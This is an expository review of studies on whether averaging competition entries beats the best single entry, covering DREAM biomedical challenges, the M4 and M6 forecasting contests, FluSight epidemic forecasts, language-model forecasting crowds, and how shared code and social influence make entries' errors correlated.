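Before DREAM5, the organisers had only scattered evidence about combining predictions. Marbach and colleagues cite the DREAM2 report for what they call anecdotal evidence that combined predictions could rank among the top performers. DREAM3 provided more detailed results, in which combined predictions won one challenge and clearly lost another.

*Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* describes a challenge in which nine teams ranked 50 yeast genes by their activity at eight time points, in a strain for which the organisers had withheld those measurements. To combine teams, the organisers added up the ranks and sorted the genes again. They started with the two best teams and added the others in order of final score. The combination of the top four beat the winner, although the third and fourth teams scored only 1.8 and 1.7, compared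 with 3.3 and 3.2 for the first two. One point on this scale is a factor of ten in probability.

The weaker teams could help because the two leaders gave almost the same answers. One leader used a form of regression with extra public data and the other averaged the most similar genes in the data provided, but their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with each other and only 0.67 with the truth. If all three sets of values have the same spread, the leaders' errors have a correlation of about 0.94, so averaging their predictions would reduce the mean squared error by only 3%.

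The top four teams could be identified only after the results were known, but a combination of all nine required no such knowledge and scored about the same as the winner.

The combined entry lost to the best single entry in a challenge on simulated gene networks, which attracted 29 teams. For the networks of 100 genes, combining the second and third teams scored better than the second team alone, but adding any other team to the winner lowered the winner's score. The winner was far ahead of the other teams. The runner-up scored about 45, while the winner's result was so unlikely under random guessing that the organisers' calculation could not represent the probability. Under the condition in the previous section, an equally weighted average of two entries does worse than the better one when the other's errors are large enough, and adding more weak entries makes the average worse still.

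The organisers attributed the winner's success mainly to a correct assumption about how measurement noise entered the data, which many other teams got wrong. They showed that a very simple method with the same assumption would have come second in the contest for 10 genes, first for 50 and joint first for 100. Combining entries was still useful to someone who did not know which team was best. When the organisers started with the second-placed team and added progressively weaker entries, the combined score fell much more slowly than the scores of the added teams.

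In a third DREAM3 challenge, seven teams had to match four sets of measurements to proteins in a signalling pathway. No team got more than two right, which is not significantly better than guessing. But five of the seven correctly identified the kinase, an enzyme that activates other proteins. If all seven had guessed independently, five or more would have chosen that answer about once in a thousand times. The most popular answers were significantly better than chance for two of the four proteins. For the other two, the organisers' task description was misleading. It told teams to choose between the active and inactive forms, but the measurements covered both together, and voting could not correct the shared error this caused.

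*Network topology and parameter estimation* reports that combined solutions also matched or beat the best entry in a later round, the DREAM7 contest on a simulated network with hidden parameters. This held both for estimating the parameters and for finding three missing links.

### Finding mutations in tumours

One DREAM contest allows an unusually direct comparison because its organisers used the same three simulated tumours for two tasks. They used a program called BAMSurgeon to insert artificial mutations into real DNA sequence data from cell lines, and asked teams to find the mutations.

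The first task was to find single-letter changes in the DNA. In *Combining tumor genome simulation with crowdsourcing to benchmark somatic single-nucleotide-variant detection*, Ewing, Houlahan and colleagues (2015) analysed 248 submissions and found that a combination of methods beat the best individual one on all three tumours. *Valection*, a later study that reused the data, counts 261 sets of predictions from 21 teams.

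The second task was to find structural variants, in which a long stretch of DNA is missing, duplicated, inverted or inserted. In *Combining accurate tumor genome simulation with crowdsourcing*, Lee, Ewing and colleagues (2018) report on 204 submissions from 15 teams. They scored each submission by its F-score, a kind of average of precision (the share of reported variants that are real) and recall (the share of real variants that the team reported). The combined entry kept a variant if a majority of the top k submissions, one per team, had reported it.

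On the first tumour, the best combination scored 0.92 and the best entry 0.91. This is better called a tie, because Lee and colleagues identified the best combination only after ranking the teams by their scores and comparing combinations of different sizes. On the second tumour, every combination scored below the best entry. Lee and colleagues conclude that, unlike nearly all previous DREAM contests, this one showed no benefit from the wisdom of crowds.

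Precision and recall help to explain why. On the first tumour, the top teams reported almost no false variants but missed more than a tenth of the real ones, and they missed more on the other two tumours. A majority vote is good at removing false variants that only one or two teams report, but here there were few to remove. The combinations had a precision of at least 0.993, so nearly all the differences in their scores came from recall.

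A majority vote improves recall only if most of its members can find the variants that the best one misses. Suppose three programs each find 90% of the real variants and miss them independently. A majority vote will find about 97%. If one program finds 90% and the other two find 70% each, the vote will find only about 87%, less than the best program alone. Lee and colleagues suspect that the programs differed too much in what they could detect, with some relying on the amount of DNA read at each position and others on fragments that span a break. A variant that only one kind of program can detect will always lose the vote. This is consistent with Wood and colleagues' finding that disagreement can help or harm a majority vote.

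Another difficulty, which single-letter changes do not have, is that two programs can detect the same deletion but place its ends at slightly different positions. The organisers therefore treated reports within 100 letters of each other as the same variant. If the reports of a real variant are further apart than that, its votes are split.

Lee and colleagues also tested combinations drawn from all submissions, so one team could contribute several, and matched reports more strictly. The best combination of more than 15 submissions scored 0.83 on the first tumour. The drop may be partly because submissions from the same team are not independent, but the stricter matching may also have contributed.

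A more recent comparison of software tools, *A benchmarking study of individual somatic variant callers and voting-based ensembles*, shows how many combinations there are to choose from once the results are known. The tools were not competition entries, but combining entries raises the same problem. With 13 tools for single-letter changes, there are 8,178 ways to choose two or more, and varying the number of votes required gave 53,235 possible combinations. Performance usually peaked with four to six tools. The best selection differed between datasets, so results from one dataset did not settle which combination to use on another.

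### Predicting the effect of drug pairs

A contest run with the drug company AstraZeneca produced a smaller gain from combining entries. Menden, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Community assessment to advance computational prediction of cancer drug combinations*, describe 11,576 experiments that tested pairs of drugs on 85 cancer cell lines. In the part of the contest where the organisers tried combining entries, teams had to predict which pairs would be synergistic, meaning the drugs work better together than their separate effects suggest, without any earlier results for those pairs.

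The organisers used a method called the Spectral Meta-Learner, which estimates each entry's accuracy and combines the entries that appear to be best. The combination achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.693, compared with 0.688 for the best team. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on synergistic and non-synergistic pairs, so guessing gives 0.5. Combinations of randomly selected entries reached only 0.63. Random selection had worked very well in DREAM5, but here the accuracy of the members mattered.

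The combination's lead of 0.005 over the team with the highest balanced accuracy, 0.688, is very small. The organisers ranked teams in this part of the contest mainly by a different statistic and used balanced accuracy only to break ties. Another team won the contest by a considerable margin. The comparison therefore shows that the combination roughly equalled the best entry on one measure.

In a related part of the contest, where teams had earlier results for the same drug pairs, the organisers examined 118 pairs with clear synergy in more than one cell line. Every team predicted the same 22 of them poorly. If the teams failed on those pairs because the data lacked some relevant biology, combining their answers would not help.

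### Joint damage on X-rays

Combining entries has produced some of its clearest gains on medical images, although organisers have usually chosen which entries to combine after seeing the test scores. In the RA2-DREAM challenge, teams wrote programs to measure joint damage from rheumatoid arthritis in the hands and feet. Sun, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Develop Machine Learning Models*, compared the programs' results with scores that trained readers had given to the same X-rays. The challenge had separate rankings for overall damage, narrowing of the space between bones, and bone erosion. Thirteen teams reached the final test, which used 188 sets of images.

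The organisers averaged the top k entries, as ranked in the final test, for different values of k. They compared each average with the winner by repeatedly resampling the test images, and required a clear advantage across the samples. For narrowing, averages of up to five entries beat the winner, and for erosion, averages of up to ten did. For overall damage, the averages were not significantly better than the winner. Sun and colleagues also state that the average of the top nine did systematically better on overall damage. That is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant difference, so a tie seems the safest reading.

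The leading programs agreed more closely on overall damage than on the two specific kinds, which would explain why averaging improved the estimates of overall damage less. The team RYM was not among the leaders, but adding its answers improved the average substantially. Its estimates had correlations of 0.65 to 0.73 with those of the better entries, which correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.95. Most teams had used deep learning, while RYM had used a form of regression. RYM's estimates must also have contained information that the leaders' lacked, since random answers would have had even lower correlations without improving the average.

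Many of the teams had already averaged several models, some as many as 20. Sun and colleagues found no sign that those teams scored better than the others. As in DREAM5, combining different teams' work seems to have provided a benefit that combining one team's models did not.

The winners' lead was also less secure than the final ranking suggested. When the organisers ran all the programs on 50 further sets of lower-quality images from another clinical trial, some teams overtook others that had beaten them in the contest. For overall damage, two programs picked at random had a 71% chance of keeping the same order. A hospital that had adopted the winning program could not have relied on it to remain the best, and this was why the organisers tried averages.

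### Stroke lesions on brain scans

DeepISLES, a more recent case, grew out of ISLES'22, a 2022 challenge in which programs had to outline stroke-damaged brain tissue on magnetic resonance scans. In *DeepISLES*, de la Rosa, Reyes and colleagues (2025) report that 12 entries met the contest's conditions. They later worked with the three top-ranked teams to combine those teams' programs by a consensus vote, and tested the result on patients from outside the contest.

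The three programs in the combination had different strengths. The winner, SEALS, was best at detecting separate lesions, and the runner-up, NVAUTO, was best at matching their size and shape. The third, SWAN, used a different mathematical approach and an additional type of scan. On the contest's own test set of 150 scans, the combination came first, ahead of SEALS. But the organisers had chosen the three programs by their ranking on those same scans, so the comparison is biased towards the combination.

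That choice was fixed before they applied the programs to 1,685 scans from Johns Hopkins, a hospital whose data was not used in the contest, so the second comparison is much fairer. In the table, the Dice score measures how much the program's outline overlaps with the expert's, and the lesion F1 score measures how well the program finds each separate lesion. Both have a maximum of 1.

| | Median Dice | Dice exceeded in 95% of scans | Median lesion F1 | Median error in volume (ml) |
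|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepISLES | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| SEALS | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| NVAUTO | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| SWAN | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.01 |

de la Rosa and colleagues found that the combination was significantly better than every member on every measure. With so many scans, however, a test can detect very small differences. The combination had the same median Dice score as NVAUTO and did slightly worse than NVAUTO on the most difficult scans. It had a real but modest advantage in finding lesions, with an F1 score of 0.86 against 0.84 for SEALS. Its main strength was that it came first or joint first on both tasks, while each of the two leading programs was good at one and weaker at the other. The combined entry in DREAM5 had won in much the same way.

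The vote had a larger effect when the researchers used the outlines to classify each stroke in the contest's test scans as one large lesion, scattered small ones, or both. The combination reached a balanced accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 78.9% for the best member. One false or missing spot can change the classification while hardly affecting the overlap, so the classification benefits more when two programs outvote a third program's mistake. The combination still failed on some scans with small lesions in areas prone to imaging artefacts and on some patients with old stroke damage.

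The study's headline figures, a 7.4% higher Dice score and a 12.6% higher F1 score, compare DeepISLES with DAGMNet rather than with the best entry. DAGMNet is a program that other researchers had trained on the Johns Hopkins data, and the comparison used 417 of the scans. Nine radiologists who rated outlines without knowing their origin preferred those of DeepISLES to ones drawn by experts, but that test did not include the individual programs either.

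## Results from forecasting competitions

In many forecasting competitions, teams submit their entries before the outcomes occur, so nobody can tune an entry to them. The organisers can still choose which entries to average after the outcomes are known, as they often did in the biomedical challenges. Some epidemic forecasting projects prevent this by publishing a combined forecast every week before anyone knows the outcome.

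### The M6 financial competition

The M competitions are a long series of forecasting contests named after the researcher Spyros Makridakis. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports on the sixth, which ran for twelve four-week rounds from March 2022. It covered 100 assets: the shares of 50 large US companies and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share. In each round, teams submitted a portfolio and estimated the probability that each asset's return would rank in the bottom fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on up to the top.

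The organisers scored the forecasts with the ranked probability score. This is the average squared difference between the running total of a team's probabilities, added from the bottom fifth upwards, and the same running total for the actual result. Lower is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The benchmark was a forecast that gives every fifth a probability of 20%, which requires no knowledge and scores 0.16.

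Of the 163 teams in the year-long ranking, only 38 beat the forecasting benchmark. The median score was 0.162 and the mean 0.179, so some teams did much worse than if they had given every outcome the same probability. Eleven teams beat both the forecasting and investment benchmarks, and none of them improved on the forecasting benchmark by more than 2.2%.

Makridakis and colleagues tested combinations of forecasts from the 138 teams that had not simply submitted the benchmark. They ranked these teams by final score and averaged the forecasts of the top 5%, the top 10%, and so on up to all 138. The averages of the top 5, 10 and 15% (roughly 7, 14 and 21 teams) beat the best team. The organisers report no such win for larger groups, and the winning groups could be identified only after the final scores were known.

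Every average tested beat the benchmark, including the average of all 138 teams. Calculating that average requires no hindsight, since copies of the benchmark can be identified and excluded without knowing the outcomes. It would have finished 39th at worst, although 100 of the 138 teams had failed to beat the benchmark. Many of its forecasts were also old, because 39 of the 163 teams never updated their initial submission.

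The ranked probability score is a squared error, and averaging probabilities also averages their running totals, so the earlier identity applies exactly. The mean score of the 138 teams was at least 0.179, because the teams left out had all scored 0.16. For the averaged forecast to score below 0.16, the diversity must have been more than 0.019.

Much of that diversity was probably overconfidence. Makridakis and colleagues found that even the 38 teams that beat the benchmark were overconfident. Outcomes they gave a probability well above 30% happened less often than they had forecast. Averaging helps because teams are often confident about different things. Suppose one team gives an asset a 60% chance of finishing in the top fifth and 10% for each of the other fifths, and a second team does the same for the bottom fifth. If neither knows anything, each has an expected score of 0.22, while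 their average has 0.17.

Averaging ignorant teams can bring their score close to 0.16 but cannot be expected to beat it, no matter how many teams are included. Unless the average of all 138 teams was lucky, some of them must have had real information about the assets.

### Investment results in M6

The organisers scored each team's portfolio by dividing its return by the standard deviation of its daily returns, which rewarded steady earnings. The benchmark put equal amounts into all 100 assets, and 47 of the 163 teams beat it. Averaging the portfolios of the top 5% or 10% of teams produced a significantly better score than the best team's. The averaged portfolios also beat the benchmark if they excluded at least the worst 20% of teams. The average of all teams' forecasts beat its own benchmark without excluding any teams.

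Averaging portfolios works differently from averaging forecasts. On any given day, an averaged portfolio earns exactly the average of what its members earn, so averaging adds no profit. But the members' gains and losses partly cancel, which reduces the daily swings. If two portfolios have the same return and risk, and their swings are uncorrelated, averaging them leaves the return unchanged and raises the ratio of return to risk by 41%. The best team's portfolio could therefore have earned more than the averaged portfolio and still scored lower on this ratio.

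M6 also had no single best team. Across the 138 teams, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04, and the leading forecasters tended to have rather inefficient portfolios.

### Combinations inside a single entry

*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in M4, an earlier contest in the series, were combinations, mostly of statistical techniques. The second-placed method, for example, averaged seven statistical methods and one from machine learning, with weights set by a machine-learning algorithm. People often cite M4 as evidence that combinations win, but each of these combinations was a single team's entry. M6 provides a different kind of evidence because its organisers averaged the submissions of separate teams.

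The M4 organisers prepared a combined forecast as a benchmark. The winning entry, a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning techniques, beat it by almost 10%, but the benchmark did better than all six entries that used machine learning alone. M4 can therefore support both the claim that combining methods helps and the claim that a good team can beat a standard combination.

These results do not show how an average of the M4 teams' forecasts would have done. In DREAM5 and RA2, combining different teams' work gave a benefit that teams did not get from combining their own models. One team's models usually share data preparation and assumptions, and therefore some errors. Käso's test on M4, described earlier, did average separate forecasts, but he chose the best ones for each series after the results were known.

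### Professional economists

The survey of professional economists that Reia and Fontanari analysed seems to contradict M6. The average forecast beat every economist in fewer than 2% of forecast rounds and beat most of them in about two thirds. In the remaining third, most economists were closer to the truth than the average.

The average forecast did somewhat worse at longer range. For gross domestic product, it beat most economists in 73% of forecasts for the current quarter, 71% of those two quarters ahead and 66% of those a year ahead. Averaging lay people's guesses gave comparable results. Someone picked at random had a 15% chance of beating the average guess for the length of a paper strip and a 38% chance for the number of pages in a book.

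Some of the losses occurred because the forecasts were combined using the mean. A majority of forecasters can never be closer to the truth than the median, because at least half of them are always at the median or on the opposite side of it from the truth. The mean doesn't have this guarantee, and in one round a few extreme forecasts made it less accurate than about 85% of the economists.

A larger part of the conflict with M6 arises because Reia and Fontanari scored each round separately, whereas the M6 ranking added up twelve rounds of 100 assets. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In Reia and Fontanari's simulation of unbiased forecasters with the same spread as the real economists, the average forecast of gross domestic product was about ten times more accurate than the real average. A typical round had 37 economists, and the average of 37 independent errors is typically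 about a sixth the size of a single error. The real average's typical error was therefore about 1.6 times the spread among the economists, and most of it was shared error.

If 37 equally skilled forecasters have a shared error of that size, and both the shared and the individual errors are normally distributed, about 40% of the forecasters will be closer to the truth than their average on a typical question. The shared error moves everyone in the same direction, and those whose individual errors happen to point the other way end up closer. But these forecasters change from question to question. Over many questions, the average wins the contest because its mean squared error is about 27% lower than that of any forecaster.

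The simulated crowd beat most of its members in 99.8% of rounds, compared with 66.8% for the economists. Reia and Fontanari scored both crowds in the same way, so the scoring method does not explain the difference. It comes mainly from errors the economists shared, which averaging does not remove. In 85% of rounds, the economists' average was too far from the truth to have plausibly come from independent, unbiased forecasters. Reia and Fontanari call this bias, but they tested each round separately, so their test cannot distinguish a habit of forecasting too high from a recession that nobody expected.

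The calculation also assumes that the forecasters are equally skilled. Reia and Fontanari did not add up each economist's errors over the years, so it is unclear whether some economists beat the average in the long run. In M6, where skill varied widely, the averages that beat the best team included only high-scoring teams. Adding up the scores helps explain why an average ranks high, but does not guarantee that the average will come first.

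### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2013, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a tournament in which five research programmes forecast world events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes more than 200 questions, on subjects such as the price of oil, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. Each programme recruited its own forecasters and chose its own way of combining their probabilities. IARPA scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

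The Good Judgment Project, to which Tetlock and his co-authors belonged, won its forecasting competition. Its best combined forecasts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. They outperformed the other programmes by 40% and the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%.

All five competitors were crowds, although the result is sometimes described as a victory of the crowd over experts. The tournament shows which programme was best at recruiting, training and combining forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues do not compare the winning combination with the best individual forecaster or with an average of the five programmes, so their results do not show that a combination beat its best member.

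A simple average can be far from the best use of a crowd. Tetlock and colleagues attribute gains of roughly 10% each to better forecasters, to training, and to working in teams or prediction markets. Better statistical methods, which included pushing the averaged probabilities towards 0 or 1, added 35% over unweighted averaging. The overconfident M6 teams needed the opposite adjustment. Pushing the probabilities towards 0 or 1 probably helped with the political forecasts because each forecaster had different pieces of real information, so their average was more cautious than their combined information justified.

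The project also moved the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams each year. In the second year, the average forecast of five of these twelve-person teams beat all the other research programmes. The elite forecasters did not fall back, although some experts had predicted they would because their earlier success was luck. Because there were hundreds of questions, past scores were a good guide to who would do well next.

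### Epidemic forecasting hubs

A forecasting hub collects predictions from many teams in a common format, usually every week, and combines them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs one for influenza, called FluSight. Teams predict hospital admissions for the country and each state up to three weeks ahead, giving a range of possible values with probabilities attached. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, count 26 teams in the 2022–23 season and 30 in 2024–25. FluSight's combined forecast is the unweighted median of the teams' forecasts.

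FluSight provides a fairer test than the top-k averages in M6 because the CDC computes the combined forecast during the season and uses it to inform the public. The main measure is the weighted interval score, which is lower when a team's prediction intervals are narrow and contain the true value. The CDC usually reports this score relative to that of a baseline forecast that repeats the latest figure.

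The places in the table for 2021–22 and 2022–23 come from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024). The names of the leading models in 2022–23 come from *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*, by a participating team. The 2023–24 result comes from CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. The 2024–25 results come from the *season summary 2025* by Delphi, which competed as CMU-TimeSeries.

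| Season | Place of the combined forecast | Entries ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza 2021–22 | 2nd | One |
| Influenza 2022–23 | 5th | MOBS Gleam, CMU Timeseries, PSI-DICE, MIGHTE Ensemble |
| Influenza 2023–24 | 2nd | UMass-flusion |
| Influenza 2024–25 | 3rd at best | PSI-PROF and CMU-TimeSeries, possibly others |
| COVID-19 2024–25 | 1st | None |

The combined influenza forecast always ranked near the top but never first. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight*, which covers ten seasons up to 2024–25, also places it among the top forecasts in every season. In Italy's Influcast project, the combined forecast for 2023–24 ranked between first and third on each of the four scores given in *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025).

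In the 2024–25 COVID-19 contest, the combined forecast clearly beat the best single entry, with a mean score of 35.2 against 37.8 (lower is better), although far fewer models took part than for influenza. In that season's influenza contest, PSI-PROF scored 128.6, Delphi's own entry 139.7 and the combined forecast 140.8. Delphi warns against reading much into such overall scores, because a model's individual scores often vary by more than their mean. The gap between the combined forecast and Delphi's entry is negligible, and even PSI-PROF's lead of about 9% over the combined forecast is less certain than it appears.

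It is not even certain which entry was best. Using a different selection of forecasts from the same season, *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) ranks a model called Influpaint first of 36 by average weighted interval score but eleventh by the relative version of that score. The first score is measured in numbers of admissions, so populous states dominate it, and a model can lead by doing well in those states without being the best in most places. The ranking left out the combined forecasts, so it does not show whether Influpaint beat them.

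For a health department, the more practical comparison is with a model it could have chosen before the season. MOBS Gleam ranked first in 2022–23, but a department that relied on it for that reason in 2023–24 would have had the fifth-best forecast, while the combined forecast came second. Influpaint's lead in 2024–25 would have been even harder to foresee. It had ranked 24th of 27 on the same score in 2023–24, before its developers refined it.

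In 2023–24, the combined forecast beat the baseline in every state and territory, and its relative score varied less from place to place than any other model's. Nine of the 28 submitted models did worse than the baseline overall.

As in M4, several teams' entries in FluSight were already combinations. MIGHTE Ensemble, in the top five in both 2022–23 and 2023–24, combined several models from one team, and Delphi's entry was a weighted mixture of its own models. FluSight's median therefore includes some forecasts that were already combinations, and some of the best single entries had already gained from averaging.

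The forecasts tend to fail together when an epidemic changes direction. In 2023–24, the combined forecast's central range, which should contain the true value half the time, missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. The following season, Delphi found that its own models and the better models from other teams had predicted the downturn far too early. Almost no model was close around the peak. The models share these errors, so taking a median cannot correct them.

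Some models erred in the other direction. Redman and Mullany (2026) report in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* that their entry greatly overestimated the peak of the same season and therefore did worse than the baseline. An overestimate like this can offset the other teams' underestimates in a mean but has much less effect on a median.

### AI forecasters

Researchers have also combined forecasts from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The tournament ran from October 2023 to January 2024, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data. The researchers asked each model each question three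 times within two days of the question opening. They compared the models' median forecast with that of the human entrants, 925 of whom had answered at least one question.

The combined AI forecast was significantly better than answering 50% every time, which an earlier study had found GPT-4 alone could not do. The AI crowd roughly matched the human crowd, with no statistically significant difference between them. With only 31 questions, this is weak evidence that the two were equally good, and a further analysis could rule out only differences of medium size or larger. The study's main tests did not compare the AI crowd with the best of the twelve models, so they do not show whether combining was better than using that model alone.

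The models also shared a bias toward yes, giving average probabilities well above 50% although only about half of the events happened. Taking the median does not remove this bias if most of the models share it. Some of the twelve models were also closely related, such as GPT-4 with and without web search, so there were fewer independent forecasts than models.

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast and let them revise their own forecasts, which improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28%. Averaging the human and machine forecasts gave better results than letting the models revise, because the models gave the crowd's median too little weight or weighted it inconsistently.

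Developers have since replaced all twelve models with much stronger ones, so a tie from 2023 is a poor guide to how a current AI crowd would compare with people. As with any other entries, whether such a crowd would beat its best member depends on how correlated the members' errors are. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be too highly correlated for averaging to help much.

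## Keeping entries independent and measuring the errors they share

Teams that work separately can still submit entries that fail on the same cases, and averaging does not remove these shared errors. An organiser who wants to combine entries therefore needs rules that do not make the entries more alike, and a way to measure their shared errors once the answers are known.

### How entries become alike

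Some similarity is unavoidable because all teams learn from the same training data. Teams also tend to choose the same methods. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) describes a contest to predict energy use, held on Kaggle, a data-science competition platform. Participants could publish notebooks, which combine code with explanations. Almost 84% of the notebooks used gradient boosting trees, a version of the boosting described earlier. Nearly half dealt with preparing the data, for example by finding erroneous readings. Competitors saw sharing this code as a way to spare one another routine work, but a mistake in a popular script can end up in many entries.

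The leaderboard is another shared influence, because all teams adjust their work to scores on the same public cases. If some quirk happens to raise scores on those cases, many entries may acquire it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compares the public and final rankings of over one hundred Kaggle contests and finds little evidence that teams had substantially overfitted their entries to the public cases. This is reassuring about the entries' accuracy, but we can infer little from it about how similar they are. Teams can also copy the leaders' methods if the leaders discuss them.

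### Seeing other people's estimates

The best-known experiment on imitation used people instead of programs. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) divided 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. Each student gave five successive estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. On two questions the students learned nothing about anyone else's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. The researchers varied which questions had which condition, so four groups answered each question under each condition.

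An estimate within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, and less accurate ones earned less or nothing. Students earned nothing extra for agreeing with the group or beating it, so those who moved towards the others' estimates presumably thought the others had useful knowledge.

Some guesses were so large that the mean first guess for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 inhabitants per square kilometre, when the actual figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore averaged the logarithms of the guesses, which gives their geometric mean. For this question it was 132.

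When students saw other people's answers, the diversity of their estimates fell sharply, but the error of the group's average did not change significantly. By the identity derived earlier, the average squared error of their individual estimates must then have fallen by about as much as the diversity, so seeing the answers made students more accurate on average.

The group's answers did become less useful to an outsider. Lorenz and colleagues counted the estimates above and below the true value and took the smaller count. This number is six if the truth lies in the middle of the twelve estimates and zero if everyone errs in the same direction. It was about one lower when students had seen other answers, so the truth lay closer to the edge of the range. The students also became more confident.

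Averaging the final estimates instead of the first ones would have reduced accuracy only slightly in this experiment. But the average would have had a smaller advantage over the individual estimates, and anyone who took their close agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

Another study also found that seeing other people's answers can help individuals. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions and saw one another's answers between rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median error fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third.

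Whether social influence makes the average more accurate seems to depend on the group's first estimates. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated people who are drawn both to the group's mean and to their own first estimate. When a few guesses are very high, the arithmetic mean is above most of the estimates and pulls them upwards. This helps a group whose typical estimate is too low and harms one whose typical estimate is too high. In the Zurich experiment, the geometric mean of the first estimates was too low for all six questions, so an upward pull could only help at first. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and also found that the effect depends on the distribution of the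 first estimates, together with how far a few people dominate the network through which opinions spread.

Since an organiser cannot know beforehand whether the typical answer will be too high or too low, it is safer to collect answers before participants see anyone else's. Competitions normally keep entries secret until the deadline, so participants are more likely to imitate each other through code.

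### Sharing code during a contest

Since 2015, Kaggle has let participants publish working code while a contest is still running. Tausczik and Wang (2017), in *To Share, or Not to Share?*, studied 25 contests and found that 10% of participants shared code this way. People who were doing well, but not best, were the most likely to share. In the second half of a contest, about 8% of those between the 80th and 90th percentiles published code, compared with about 4% of those at the very top. Other participants were also more likely to modify code that resembled what had already been shared than unusual code. Public code therefore tends to spread good but conventional solutions.

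Participants who shared code later did better than others with similar earlier scores. But the top score did not improve more in contests with more sharing. The result for the median score was inconclusive because an apparent negative effect came from one unusual contest.

Hou, Chen and Gu (2021), in *Does Exposure to Shared Solutions Lead to Better Outcomes?*, examined 237 Kaggle contests with cash prizes. New teams' first submissions tended to score better when more solutions were already public, although the statistical evidence was fairly weak. Less skilled teams benefited most. Hou and colleagues report that sharing has both benefits and drawbacks for the best score in a contest. Shared code saves good teams from writing the basic parts themselves. But a large contest is valuable partly because teams search in different directions and one may find something exceptional, which is less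 likely if they all start from the same code.

Tausczik and Wang summarise an experiment on the programming platform TopCoder that gave a more favourable result. One version of the contest banned sharing and another made all submitted code public. Fewer people took part in the open version, but they produced better code.

All these studies measured individual entries. Sharing can make entries more accurate, which helps a combined entry, but also more alike, which hurts it. Suppose that twenty equally accurate entries have an error correlation of 0.3 and that public code raises it to 0.6. The mean squared error of their average then rises from 34% to 62% of a single entry's, by the earlier variance formula. Each entry's own mean squared error would have to fall by 46% to keep the average equally accurate. Organisers may therefore have good reason to encourage sharing if they want the best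 single entry, but should be more cautious if they want the best combination.

### What a prize for the closest answer does

Even teams that never see one another's work usually share some evidence, such as last year's figures. If each team submits its honest best estimate, the average gives this shared evidence too much weight. A prize for the closest answer can partly correct this by encouraging teams to submit something other than their best estimates.

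Suppose ten measurements of an unknown quantity have independent errors, each with variance 1. One measurement is public, and each of nine forecasters privately sees a different one of the rest. With no other information, a forecaster's best estimate is the average of the public measurement and their private one, and this average has an error variance of 0.5.

When the organiser averages nine such forecasts, the public measurement still has a weight of 0.5, because it has that weight in every forecast. The nine private measurements have to share the other half. The error variance of the average is

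0.5² + 0.5²/9 = 0.28

Ten equally good measurements should each have a weight of 0.1, which would give an error variance of only 0.10. Together, the nine forecasters have all the necessary evidence, but the simple average of their honest forecasts uses it badly.

If every forecaster instead gives the public measurement a weight of w, the error variance of the average is w² + (1 − w)²/9.

| Weight on the public measurement | Error variance of one forecast | Error correlation between two forecasts | Error variance of the average |
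|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.11 |

As the forecasters rely more on their private measurements, their individual forecasts get worse, but the average improves until w, the weight on the public figure, falls to 0.1. Below 0.1, the average gets worse again, though it remains better than the honest average as long as w is above −0.3. A negative weight means moving away from the public figure.

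Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, illustrate why contestants might exaggerate. Suppose the honest forecasts lie close together and the outcome will probably be far from all of them. If all n contestants report honestly, each wins about one time in n. But a contestant who shifts their forecast just beyond the others on one side will win whenever the outcome falls on that side, which is nearly half the time.

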